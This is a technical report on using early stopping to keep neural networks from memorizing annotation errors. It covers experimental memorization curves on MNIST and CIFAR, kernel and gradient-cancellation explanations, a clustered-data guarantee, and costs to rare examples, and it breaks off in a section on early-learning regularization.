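# Early stopping as a defense against fitting annotation errors

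## What early stopping is and what it is meant to prevent

Early stopping means ending a model's training before the model fits its training data as closely as it could, or going back to a version saved earlier. Engineers have long used it against overfitting, which is when a model matches its training examples better than it matches new examples of the same kind. This report covers its narrower use against annotation errors. People who label data make mistakes, and a model that trains long enough on wrong labels will usually learn to output them. Early stopping is meant to produce a model that has learned the task but not yet the mistakes.

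### The basic terms

A training set is a collection of examples, each consisting of an input and a label, the answer that the model should give for that input. A postal service that wants a machine to read handwritten postcodes might collect 60,000 images of single digits and pay clerks to label each one by typing the digit it shows. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers in many small steps so that its outputs match the labels more often. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch, and training often takes dozens or hundreds of epochs. Along the way, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, any of which can be used as the finished model.

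High agreement with the training labels does not show that a model will do well on new examples. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrate this with two students who prepare for an exam using papers from earlier years. One memorizes every past answer but gets stuck on new questions. The other memorizes poorly but is good at finding patterns, and gets about 90% right on old and new questions alike. Only new questions show which student has learned the patterns. Engineers check a model in the same way during training, using a validation set of examples held back from the training data. They also hold back a test set for the final measurement. In the form of early stopping that the textbook describes as most common, engineers measure the validation error after each epoch and end training once it has failed to fall by more than some small amount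 for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience.

Now suppose the answer key to the old exam papers contains misprints. The student who memorizes will reproduce them, while the student who looks for patterns will disagree with the key wherever it is wrong and so score lower on the old papers. These misprints correspond to annotation errors, which are training labels that differ from the correct ones. The term also covers wrong answer keys and mistaken rewards, which replace labels when a model learns by trial and error.

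Annotation errors come in two kinds, and the difference matters a great deal for early stopping. An error is random if nothing about the input helps to predict it once the true class is known. A clerk whose finger slips on the keyboard makes random errors. In symbols, with $x$ for the input, $y$ for the true class and $\tilde{y}$ for the label that the clerk typed, errors are random when

$$P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y) = P(\tilde{y} \mid y).$$

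If all the wrong classes are also equally likely, the errors are symmetric. A clerk who sometimes hits the key next to the right one makes asymmetric errors, labeling many 3s as 4s and few as 9s, but no one could tell from the images which 3s will be mislabeled.

A systematic error recurs on inputs that share some feature. For example, a clerk might read every 1 with a long upstroke as a 7, and a model can learn to predict these errors from the upstroke. Most controlled experiments use random errors because they are easy to generate, but real errors are often not random. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), describes a statistical test on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with real labeling mistakes. The test found that the errors depend on the image.

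Validation sets can contain the same mistakes as training sets. A clean validation set has verified labels, while a noisy one has labels from the same process that labeled the training set. Often only a noisy set is available.

### Networks can fit wrong labels, and tend to fit them late

The concern about memorized errors rests on an older experiment, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An image-recognition network of about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.78% on test images, chance level for ten classes, compared with about 86% when trained on the true labels. Training on the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On the much larger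 ImageNet, a network matched 95.2% of more than a million random training labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

The researchers also corrupted only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. At every level of corruption, the networks eventually fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones, which is known as interpolation. The final test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper, still treats the random-label result as a central puzzle about why networks generalize at all. These results matter for early stopping because an ordinary network has ample capacity to fit its annotators' mistakes, so something other than the network's size has to protect against them.

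Early stopping may limit the fitting of annotation errors because networks tend to learn real patterns before they fit wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The researchers also estimated the complexity of the networks' decision boundaries by counting the images for which a tiny change to the pixels could alter the predicted class. That count rose sharply as the networks went from learning the real pattern to fitting the noise. The researchers interpreted these results as showing that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorize exceptions later.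 Many later methods for training on flawed labels build on this finding. Some assume that examples with persistently small training error are probably labeled correctly, an assumption that *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes as a cornerstone of the field.

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, but not always. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, addition in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, with some of the answers replaced by wrong ones. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. The same reversal appeared on MNIST. Both experiments computed each update from the entire training set, whereas networks usually train on small batches, which limits how far the result applies to ordinary practice.

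### What happens to the mislabeled examples

Two quantities make the process visible. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of mislabeled training examples and $\hat{y}_i(t)$ the model's prediction for example $i$ after epoch $t$. The memorized fraction is the share of mislabeled examples on which the model outputs the wrong label it was given:

$$M(t) = \frac{\text{number of examples in } \mathcal{N} \text{ with } \hat{y}_i(t) = \tilde{y}_i}{\text{number of examples in } \mathcal{N}}.$$

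The retained fraction is the share on which the model outputs the true class in spite of the label:

$$R(t) = \frac{\text{number of examples in } \mathcal{N} \text{ with } \hat{y}_i(t) = y_i}{\text{number of examples in } \mathcal{N}}.$$

The two need not add up to one, since the model may output some third class.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked both on MNIST. They replaced a chosen share of the labels on the 60,000 training digits, each with one of the nine wrong digits chosen uniformly at random, then trained a small network with two hidden layers for 200 epochs. They repeated each setting ten times. The averages are below, with test accuracy measured against correct labels.

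| Wrong labels | R at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | M reaches 10% (epoch) | M reaches 50% (epoch) | M reaches 90% (epoch) | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.96 | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 0.96 | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 0.94 | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 0.83 | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

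When 20% of the labels were wrong, about 12,000 digits were mislabeled. After five epochs, the network still gave the true class for roughly 11,500 of them and had memorized the false label for at most 3%. Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, it gave the true class for 83% of the mislabeled digits. This was possible because the wrong labels were spread over nine digits, so the correct digit was still the most frequent label among similar-looking images.

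Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorization of the wrong labels began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete around epochs 18 to 23. Many digits passed through a third class on the way from the true class to the false label. With 80% wrong labels, the network assigned a third class to 36% of the mislabeled digits around epoch 16, but to only 3% by the end. After 200 epochs, it had memorized between 96% and 98% of the errors at every noise level in the table, and test accuracy had dropped to roughly the share of training labels that were correct.

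In a comparison run without wrong labels, however, test accuracy peaked at 98.6% around epoch 109 and ended at 98.5%, so stopping early would have gained almost nothing. This agrees with Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, who write that early stopping seldom helps much when labels are correct and the classes are truly separable, but is crucial when labels are noisy.

These curves come from one small network and artificial errors. Baygorrea and Gomes found a similar pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and with other training settings, but they did not test larger architectures or real annotators' mistakes.

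### What the defense depends on

Early stopping works only if the model learns the correct pattern faster than it fits the annotation errors. If this difference in speed, called the learning-speed gap, is large enough, there is a stopping window, a span of training in which the model has learned the correct pattern but has not yet fitted most of the errors. On MNIST with 20% wrong labels, the window ran roughly from epoch 5 to epoch 11 of a 200-epoch run.

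There is not always a good point to stop training. When Baygorrea and Gomes made every label wrong, test accuracy was below chance from the first epoch onward and ended at 0.5%. The network had learned from the labels which digit an image was *not*, so no checkpoint was worth keeping. The type of error matters too. When they relabeled 40% of the images of each digit as the next digit up, such as 3s as 4s, the network gave 21% of the mislabeled images their false label after one epoch. Nearly all of that was a general confusion between neighboring digits. After allowing for this confusion, the network still began fitting individual errors around epoch 7, compared with epoch 12 when the same number of errors were spread evenly. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) maps the conditions under which early stopping helps in a simplified mathematical model of training.

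Early stopping also requires finding the window. The memorized and retained fractions show where it lies, but computing them requires the true labels of the mislabeled examples, and an engineer who had those would correct the training set instead. Training accuracy, which measures agreement with the labels as given, is available without extra work. With 20% wrong labels, it rose from 79% at epoch 5 to 99% at epoch 200 while the network got worse at reading digits, so choosing the checkpoint where it was highest would select the worst one. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested rules for choosing a checkpoint without clean labels, with very uneven results.

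### Two different harms

Label errors can lower a model's accuracy on correctly labeled test examples, and they can also lead it to reproduce the annotators' mistakes. Discussions of label errors often fail to separate these two kinds of damage, which are easy to confuse in the MNIST runs because both grew together.

A model that has memorized a high fraction of the wrong labels may still have learned the task. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues warn that training until a model interpolates noisy data "is typically a bad idea", and for the MNIST network it clearly was. But Liu and Lu found that among networks large enough to fit every wrong answer in their arithmetic task, the larger ones did better on new sums. Even with 80% of the answers wrong, a network's weights contained the correct rule. Its raw output was badly corrupted, but when the researchers kept only the dominant periodic component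 of each neuron's weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect.

Which harm matters more depends on how the network is used. The postal service needs accuracy on new digits if it wants to read new mail, but it needs a high retained fraction if it wants to search its own archive for mistyped labels, because a network that has memorized a wrong label will predict that same label.

Random and systematic annotation errors affect predictions on new inputs differently. A model can reproduce a random error only on the training example that carried it, because nothing in a new image indicates that the clerk would have mistyped its label. Fitting random errors still causes mistakes on new images, but they are scattered and don't repeat the clerk's. A systematic error carries over to new inputs. A network that has learned to read every 1 with a long upstroke as a 7 will do so on all future mail. If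 such digits make up one in a hundred, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, which an engineer could easily miss. A validation set labeled by the same clerk would be misleading, because it would count those misreadings as correct, and measured accuracy would rise as the model learned them.

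## Why networks usually learn the correct pattern before random errors

Networks fit random annotation errors slowly because learning one error does not make the next easier to learn. In contrast, learning from one correctly labeled image of a 3 makes other 3s easier to recognize. Researchers have formalized this intuition in several ways, the simplest of which requires only a squared loss and a fixed measure of similarity between training examples.

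### Fast and slow directions

Suppose a network has to tell 3s from 8s, with the label +1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8. Let $f_i$ be the network's output on training image $i$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ the label that the clerk typed. Training lowers the squared loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (\tilde{y}_i - f_i)^2$$

by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the network's weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A step that corrects the output on image $j$ also changes the output on image $i$. The size of this side effect depends on how similarly the two outputs respond to each weight $w$:

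$$K_{ij} = \sum_w \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial w}.$$

The matrix $K$ of all these similarities is the kernel. If the steps are very small, training time $t$ runs continuously, and the vector of remaining errors $r = \tilde{y} - f$ changes according to

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -K r.$$

As long as the kernel stays fixed, this equation splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of $K$. An eigenvector is a pattern of changes across the training set, such as "up on every 3 and down on every 8", that the kernel merely multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Along each eigenvector, the remaining error shrinks exponentially:

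$$r_\lambda(t) = r_\lambda(0)\, e^{-\lambda t}.$$

A pattern's eigenvalue is large when many examples reinforce one another's updates, and small when the pattern involves little more than one example. Training therefore fits shared patterns quickly and the peculiarities of single examples slowly.

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) presented this derivation as a motivation for early stopping. They also proved that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed during training. A fixed kernel is an approximation for real networks, and they checked it on 512 MNIST digits with networks of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer. The widest network closely followed the predicted exponential curve. The narrower ones converged faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training.

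Each training step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved that the training loss of a sufficiently wide two-layer network closely follows this rule. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error halves in about 7 steps when $\lambda = 10$ and in about 690 steps when $\lambda = 0.1$.

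### An example with 20% wrong labels

Suppose we flip 200 labels at random in a set of 1,000 images of 3s and 8s. We use a very simple kernel, in which every image has a similarity of about 0.11 with itself, 0.0099 with each other image of the same digit, and −0.0099 with each image of the other digit. The similarity between two different 3s is only 9% of a 3's similarity with itself, but these small similarities add up over 1,000 images. The pattern "up on every 3 and down on every 8" has the eigenvalue $\lambda = 10$, while the other 999 directions, which distinguish individual images, all have $\lambda = 0.1$.

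It helps to measure each output in units of the image's true label, so that positive means correct. In these units, 800 of the labels are +1 and 200 are −1, with an average of 0.6. The shared direction can carry only this average. A flipped image, whose label is −1, needs another −1.6 from the individual directions, and a correctly labeled image needs +0.4. If all outputs start at zero, then

$$f_{\text{flipped}}(t) = 0.6\,(1 - e^{-10t}) - 1.6\,(1 - e^{-0.1t}),$$

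$$f_{\text{correct}}(t) = 0.6\,(1 - e^{-10t}) + 0.4\,(1 - e^{-0.1t}).$$

| Training time $t$ | Output on correctly labeled images | Output on flipped images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 4.7 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| 30 | 0.98 | −0.92 |

At first the network treats both groups almost alike, because it has learned only what 3s and 8s look like. Its output on the flipped images is most strongly correct at about $t = 0.37$. The individual directions then slowly move that output toward the wrong label, and it changes sign at about $t = 4.7$, when the stopping window closes. The network gives the true class for all 200 flipped images until then, and for none of them afterwards. In real networks the individual eigenvalues differ from image to image, so the memorized fraction rises gradually, as it did on MNIST.

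The window exists only because the two eigenvalues are far apart. If both were 10, the output on a flipped image would be $-(1 - e^{-10t})$, which has the wrong sign as soon as training starts.

In this simplified example, stopping early would let the network recover the correct training labels but would not change its accuracy on new digits. A new 3 resembles all the training images of 3s equally, so the individual directions cancel out on it, and the network would classify it correctly however long training went on. In most real networks, fitting a mislabeled image also changes the predictions for new images that look like it, which lowers test accuracy. The size of this effect depends on the kernel, and *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* identifies kernels for which stopping early gives no benefit.

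### Do real networks have such directions?

The derivation is of little use unless real kernels have a large gap between fast and slow directions and correct labels lie along the fast ones. Arora and colleagues checked the second condition on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR. The true labels lay much more along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues than random labels did, and gradient descent fitted them faster. This explains why Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had observed slower training on random labels. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes the same difference in alignment between correctly and falsely labeled data. Random labels align less with the fast directions because a list of independent random signs has, on average, an equal share of its squared length along every eigenvector. When most eigenvalues are small, most of that squared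 length therefore lies along slow directions.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, measured the gap between eigenvalues for a network with about 270,000 parameters on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. They computed the singular values of the matrix of derivatives from which the kernel $K$ is built. The squares of these singular values are the eigenvalues of $K$. Only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, so all the other eigenvalues were less than a hundredth of the largest. This gap is at least as wide as the one between 10 and 0.1 in the example. The distribution of singular values looked much the same before and after training.

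The proofs require much larger networks than anyone uses. In the convergence theorem that Arora and colleagues built on, the required number of neurons grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples. For 1,000 images, that is about $10^{18}$ neurons, before counting the other factors in the requirement. The measurements on ordinary networks are better evidence that the mechanism operates in practice.

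### How correct labels cancel wrong ones

The same effect appears in the gradients of individual examples, without any eigenvectors. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, studied networks with two classes whose output $f$ is a probability between 0 and 1. The gradient of the loss on one example is

$$(f - \tilde{y})\,\nabla h,$$

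where $h$ is the network's raw output before its conversion to a probability. The vector $\nabla h$ depends on the image but not on its label, and similar images have similar $\nabla h$. Flipping a label changes the sign of the first factor and so turns the gradient around. On MNIST images of 0s and 1s with 30% wrong labels, the summed gradient of the mislabeled images in a class pointed almost exactly opposite to that of the correctly labeled ones.

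At the start of training, $f$ is about 0.5 for every image, so each image pushes about equally hard. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the summed gradient of the mislabeled images equals that of the correctly labeled ones times $-\alpha$, with

$$\alpha = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.2$, $\alpha$ is 0.25, and the wrong labels' only effect is to cancel a quarter of the gradient from the correct labels. The network moves in the same direction as it would with perfect labels, but its steps are $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha) = 60\%$ as long. Liu and colleagues proved that as long as the gradients from correct and wrong labels oppose each other in this way, each small step lowers the loss on the correctly labeled examples and raises it on the mislabeled ones. They call this clean-priority learning.

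It ends because of its own success. As the network learns the class, the factor $f - \tilde{y}$ shrinks toward 0 on correctly labeled images and grows toward 1 in size on mislabeled ones. Each mislabeled image then pushes harder and each correct one more weakly, so $\alpha$ rises. If the network gives every image of a class the same probability $f$ of belonging to its true class, the two sides balance when

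$$p f = (1-p)(1-f), \quad \text{that is, when } f = 1 - p.$$

With 20% wrong labels, this happens at a probability of 0.8. That corresponds to an output of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to +1, which is where the shared direction levels off in the example with 3s and 8s. Beyond this point, the network can lower its loss only by treating individual images differently, so it starts to fit the errors.

Liu and colleagues measured the ratio between the two summed gradients while a network learned to tell 7s from 9s with 40% wrong labels. The ratio began near the predicted value of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and fell steadily to about 1 at or before the point of best test accuracy. Meanwhile, the network's disagreement with the wrong labels rose from 50% toward 100%, and it fell only after that point. These measurements support an assumption that the proof depends on, which is that the gradients keep opposing each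 other for some time. The researchers justify this assumption by noting that $\nabla h$ stays nearly constant in very wide networks.

With more than two classes, the correct labels have a larger advantage. If there are $C$ classes and the errors are symmetric, the ratio at the start is about

$$\frac{(C-1)(1-p)}{p}.$$

If errors are spread evenly across the other nine digits, the correct label for a digit is 36 times as common as any particular wrong one when 20% of the labels are wrong, and still 2.25 times as common when 80% are wrong. This is why the MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes could still recover most true labels at 80% noise. The correct label loses its lead only when 90% of the labels are wrong, since all ten labels are then equally common.

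Asymmetric errors reduce this advantage. At the start of training, a network with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1. The average push on each output for images of one digit is the share of those images with that output's label, minus 0.1. If 40% of the 3s are labeled 4, the push toward 3 is 0.5 and the push toward 4 is 0.3. If the same errors are spread evenly over the nine other digits, the push toward 4 is −0.06, so the network learns from the start that a 3 is not a 4. The positive push toward the wrong label explains the early confusion between neighboring digits that Baygorrea and Gomes found with asymmetric errors.

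### Why some networks fit wrong answers first

Experiments by Liu and Lu challenge the cancellation argument, because their networks fitted wrong answers in modular arithmetic slightly faster than right ones. Liu and Lu also use gradients to explain this result. They measure progress on a group of examples by taking the overlap between the group's gradient and the gradient of the whole training set, then dividing by the number of examples in the group. At the start of training, the gradients of the right and wrong answers partly conflicted, but the network made progress on both groups. Because there were fewer wrong answers, it made more progress on each of them.

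This contradicts the prediction that the loss on mislabeled examples should rise at first. A likely reason is that the cancellation argument requires similar inputs to share a label, and in modular arithmetic they usually don't. For a network that receives the two numbers separately, 5 + 3 and 5 + 4 are similar inputs, but sums that share only one number never have the same answer. The network therefore has no common pattern to learn early, so little cancels the effect of the wrong answers.

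Images are different, so a reversal on MNIST would be a more serious problem for the theory. Liu and Lu report one for the first epoch, which in their setup consisted of a single update:

| Wrong labels | Epoch | Match with wrong labels | Match with correct labels | Match with wrong labels expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.5% | 46.3% | 6.0% |
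| 20% | 1 | 10.8% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 5.7% | 48.1% | 5.8% |

The last column estimates how often the network would match the wrong labels by chance. After one update, the network named the wrong digit for 97% of the correctly labeled images. If it did equally badly on the mislabeled ones, whose labels were chosen at random from the nine wrong digits, it would match about 10.8% of those labels without having fitted any of them. The measured values are almost the same, so the MNIST figures are not evidence that the network learned the wrong labels first. Chance cannot explain the result in modular arithmetic, where a random wrong answer is one of 112.

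Liu and Lu expect the reversal to weaken or disappear with small batches. A mislabeled example pushes the network toward its wrong label only when it is in the batch, and that push rarely continues in the next batch, while nearly every batch pushes the network toward the correct pattern. Liu and colleagues also expect clean-priority learning to occur when training in batches, if the batches are large enough that most labels in each are correct.

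### A guarantee for clustered data

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak went further and proved that early stopping can recover every true label. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The inputs are vectors of length 1 that fall into clusters. Every input lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of its cluster's center, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same true class. A class may consist of several clusters.
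- The classes correspond to numbers between −1 and 1 that are at least $\delta$ apart.
- In each cluster, at most a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, with $p \le \delta/8$. It does not matter which ones.
- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function and enough neurons. Training adjusts only the first layer, by gradient descent on the squared loss over the whole training set, from a random start.

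If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, with high probability there is a training step at which the network's output is closest to the true label for every training example, including the mislabeled ones, and for every new input within $\varepsilon$ of a cluster center. The number of steps and neurons required depends on the number of clusters and how distinct they are, but not on the number of training examples.

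The limit on $p$ follows from averaging. Early in training, the network gives nearly the same output for all members of a cluster, so a few wrong labels shift that output only a little. When each cluster consists of identical inputs, the researchers show that the shift is at most $4p$. If $p \le \delta/8$, the shift is at most $\delta/2$, half the distance to the nearest other class.

For two classes labeled −1 and +1, $\delta$ is 2 and the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster. For ten classes spaced evenly along the same line, $\delta$ is 2/9 and the limit drops to 2.8%. Real networks tolerate far more wrong labels than this. The limit is low partly because the classes are placed on a line, where the average of two distant labels can fall on a third class's label. Practical classifiers have a separate output for each class, which avoids this problem.

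The theorem's second claim concerns how far the weights travel. While the network learns the true labels, they stay close to their random starting values, within a distance that grows roughly with the square root of the number of clusters. Fitting the wrong labels takes them much farther. Two nearly identical images with different labels require a function that changes steeply between them, and steep functions need large changes to the weights. For $n$ training examples in $q$ clusters, the distance needed to fit all the wrong labels is at least of the order of

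$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,n}{q}}\;\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

The distance a network's weights must move to fit the wrong labels grows with the number of wrong labels and the tightness of the clusters. In the researchers' tests on 3,000 MNIST digits, networks moved farther from their starting point when more labels were wrong. Early stopping works here by keeping the weights near their starting values. The researchers note that an explicit penalty on the distance traveled could do the same.

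If $\varepsilon$ is zero, all the inputs in a cluster are identical and early stopping is unnecessary. A network cannot give two outputs for the same input, so it never fits the errors. In the example with 3s and 8s, this would correspond to individual eigenvalues of zero. Early stopping matters only when a network can separate a mislabeled example from its neighbors, but only with difficulty.

Liu and colleagues object that real data rarely form such tight clusters. The theorem requires several correctly labeled examples at practically the same location as each mislabeled one, and photographs of cats are not near-copies of one another. Li and colleagues had motivated the assumption by suggesting that realistic data form clusters in a suitable representation, such as one that a network learns, rather than in the raw pixels. The few large singular values they measured on CIFAR-10 fit this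 idea. The objection still applies to the guarantee, because the theorem is about the inputs as given. When a standard image network was trained on all of CIFAR-10 and stopped early, the losses of correctly labeled and mislabeled images were approximately separable at 30% label corruption but overlapped at 50%.

### Networks that learn their own features

All the proofs so far assume that the network's kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs, stays nearly fixed during training. Practical networks learn new features as they train, and this changes their kernels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a case in which the network does learn features.

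In their model, each image consists of two patches. One contains the signal, a fixed pattern $\mu$ multiplied by the true class, +1 or −1. The other contains random noise that is unrelated to the class and differs between images, like the background of a photograph. This noise is part of the image and is distinct from the label errors, which come from flipping each label with some probability below one half. A small convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches.

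The researchers split what each filter has learned into a signal coefficient $\gamma$, which measures how strongly it responds to the pattern $\mu$, and a noise coefficient $\nu_i$ for the background of each training image $i$. Averaged over the filters and up to a small error, the network's output in favor of the label it was given is

$$\nu_i + \gamma \ \text{ for a correctly labeled image}, \qquad \nu_i - \gamma \ \text{ for a mislabeled image}.$$

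The signal a network has learned and the image background it has memorized both help it fit a correctly labeled image. For a mislabeled image, the two conflict, and the network predicts the wrong label only once it has memorized that image's background more strongly than it has learned the signal.

Training then goes through two stages. In the first, the signal coefficient grows faster than each noise coefficient $\nu_i$, because every correctly labeled image contributes to the signal coefficient, whereas only image $i$ contributes to $\nu_i$. By the end of this stage, the network assigns every image to its true class, including the mislabeled ones. In the second stage, the correctly labeled images produce ever smaller gradients because the network already fits them. The mislabeled images still have large losses, so their noise coefficients keep growing until a fixed share of them overtake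 the signal. The signal coefficient may shrink for a while but never reaches zero, so the network retains the pattern. This is the fading dominance that Liu and colleagues described, derived here for a network whose features change.

If training stops after the first stage, the test error is at most $\exp(-d/(C'n))$, where $d$ is the number of values in a patch, $n$ the number of training images and $C'$ a constant. The theorem requires $d$ to be at least of the order of $n^2$, so this bound is tiny. If training continues until the loss converges, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flipping probabilities, for instance 10% when each class has 20% flipped labels. This second result depends on an unusual test set in which every image reuses a background from the training set with some random variation, chosen to imitate misleading features that recur in real data. The theorem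 therefore proves harm for new images that resemble mislabeled training images, but it does not establish the same increase in error for images with entirely new backgrounds.

The researchers also trained a VGG network, a standard type for image recognition, on the airplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Its agreement with the wrong labels fell and then climbed to 100%, as the theory predicts. Its test accuracy stayed below that of the same network trained on correct labels. At epochs 1 and 41, a method for estimating which pixels drive a decision highlighted clear patterns, such as airplane wings and car outlines. By epochs 81 and 121, the patterns were messy and included parts of the background. These pictures fit the account of signal and noise but cannot confirm it by themselves, because they cover only a few images and such methods show only roughly what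 a network uses.

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) reached a similar conclusion for a different task, in which a network predicts a number that depends on one direction in the input, and the training targets contain random errors. A network with $m$ neurons that starts from small random weights learns the relevant direction in a time that does not depend on $m$, but overfits only after a time proportional to $m$. In between, the test error stays roughly constant, which leaves a long window for stopping. Unlike the network of Han and colleagues, theirs partly unlearns the relevant direction once it overfits. Their main results come from a statistical physics approximation that matched simulations of two-layer networks well but is not a full proof.

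### What the derivations assume

All of these arguments require errors that form no pattern of their own. The 200 flipped digits in the example share no feature through which the network could learn them together. Han and colleagues ensure the same thing by making the patches so large that the backgrounds of any two images are almost perpendicular, and they state that their analysis does not cover errors that depend on the image. If mislabeled images did share a feature, that feature could have a large eigenvalue, and the network might learn the errors as fast as the correct labels. The theorem of Li and colleagues lets an adversary choose which labels to corrupt, but its limit on errors applies to each cluster separately, so it does not cover a clerk who misreads a whole cluster.

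The arguments also concern training that passes over the same data many times. With a learning rate of 0.01, the flipped images in the example change sign after about 470 steps, each of which uses all the images. A network trained on each image only once would take just one small step toward each wrong label. Montanari and Urbani note that, under weak assumptions, the gap between training and test error vanishes as long as training does not revisit any data.

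Finally, correct labels must outnumber wrong ones among similar inputs. In the example, the window closes at

$$t = \frac{\ln\big(2(1-p)\big)}{0.1},$$

which gives 4.7 for 20% wrong labels, 1.8 for 40% and 0 for 50%. With many classes it is enough for the correct label to be the most common one. But the condition has to hold locally, among the images that the network treats as similar, and an average over the whole training set can hide places where it fails. A correctly labeled 3 in a rare handwriting has few similar images to reinforce it. If it looks more like an 8 than like other 3s, the shared pattern even works against it, and the network can fit its correct label only as slowly as it fits an error.

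## What stopping early costs, and methods that stop only part of the training

Rare or difficult examples with correct labels can take as long to learn as errors, so stopping early can also prevent a network from learning them. To measure this effect, suppose we add some correctly labeled images in unusual handwriting to the earlier set of 1,000 images of 3s and 8s with 200 flipped labels. Two images in the same unusual handwriting have a similarity of 0.0099, but zero similarity to the rest of the set. A group of $m$ such images then has its own shared direction, with eigenvalue $0.1 + 0.0099\,m$. The table below shows when the network's output gets halfway to an image's label, and how far it has come at $t = 0.37$, when the network does best on the flipped images.

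| Training image | Time to get halfway to its label | Output toward its label at $t = 0.37$ |
|---|---|---|
| Common handwriting, correct label | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Rare handwriting, one of 10 similar images | 3.5 | 0.07 |
| Rare handwriting, no similar images | 6.3 | 0.04 |
| Common handwriting, wrong label | 11.6 | −0.53 |

At $t = 0.37$ the outputs for the rare images are so close to zero that a slight resemblance to the other digit would give them the wrong sign. Training until $t = 4.7$ would raise the output for the group of ten to 0.61, but by then the output for every image with a flipped label is near zero. No rule based on learning speed can separate a mislabeled 8 from a single 3 that resembles the 8s just as closely, because the equations are the same for both.

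Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found that real networks also learn rare examples late. They built 20 classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and gave each class five subgroups ranging from 500 images down to 32. The smaller a photograph's subgroup was, the later the network settled on its label. On CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, discarding the examples the network learned last did little better than discarding examples at random, and it did worse than random when all the labels were correct.

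Maini and colleagues found that how quickly a network forgets an example is a better sign of a wrong label than how quickly it learns it. They trained a network to convergence on half of the data, then continued training it on the other half. The network soon stopped giving the wrong labels from the first half, but forgot rare examples slowly. Given a random pair of CIFAR-10 photographs, one mislabeled and one correctly labeled, learning time identified the mislabeled one in 74% of cases and forgetting time in 94%. Measuring forgetting time requires the network to memorize the errors first, which early stopping is meant to prevent.

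In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) stopped an ordinary training run after 25 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric label errors. Of the training labels that matched the network's predictions, 95% were correct, so the network had largely avoided fitting the errors. But its predictions matched only 75% of all the correct labels.

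### Holding on to early predictions

Early-learning regularization lets training continue but adds a penalty that keeps the network close to its own earlier predictions. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, store a target $t_i$ for every training example. It is a running average of the class probabilities $p_i$ that the network has given for that example:

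$$t_i \leftarrow \beta\, t_i + (1-\beta)\, p_i, \qquad 0 \le \beta < 1.$$

The loss for $n$ examples is

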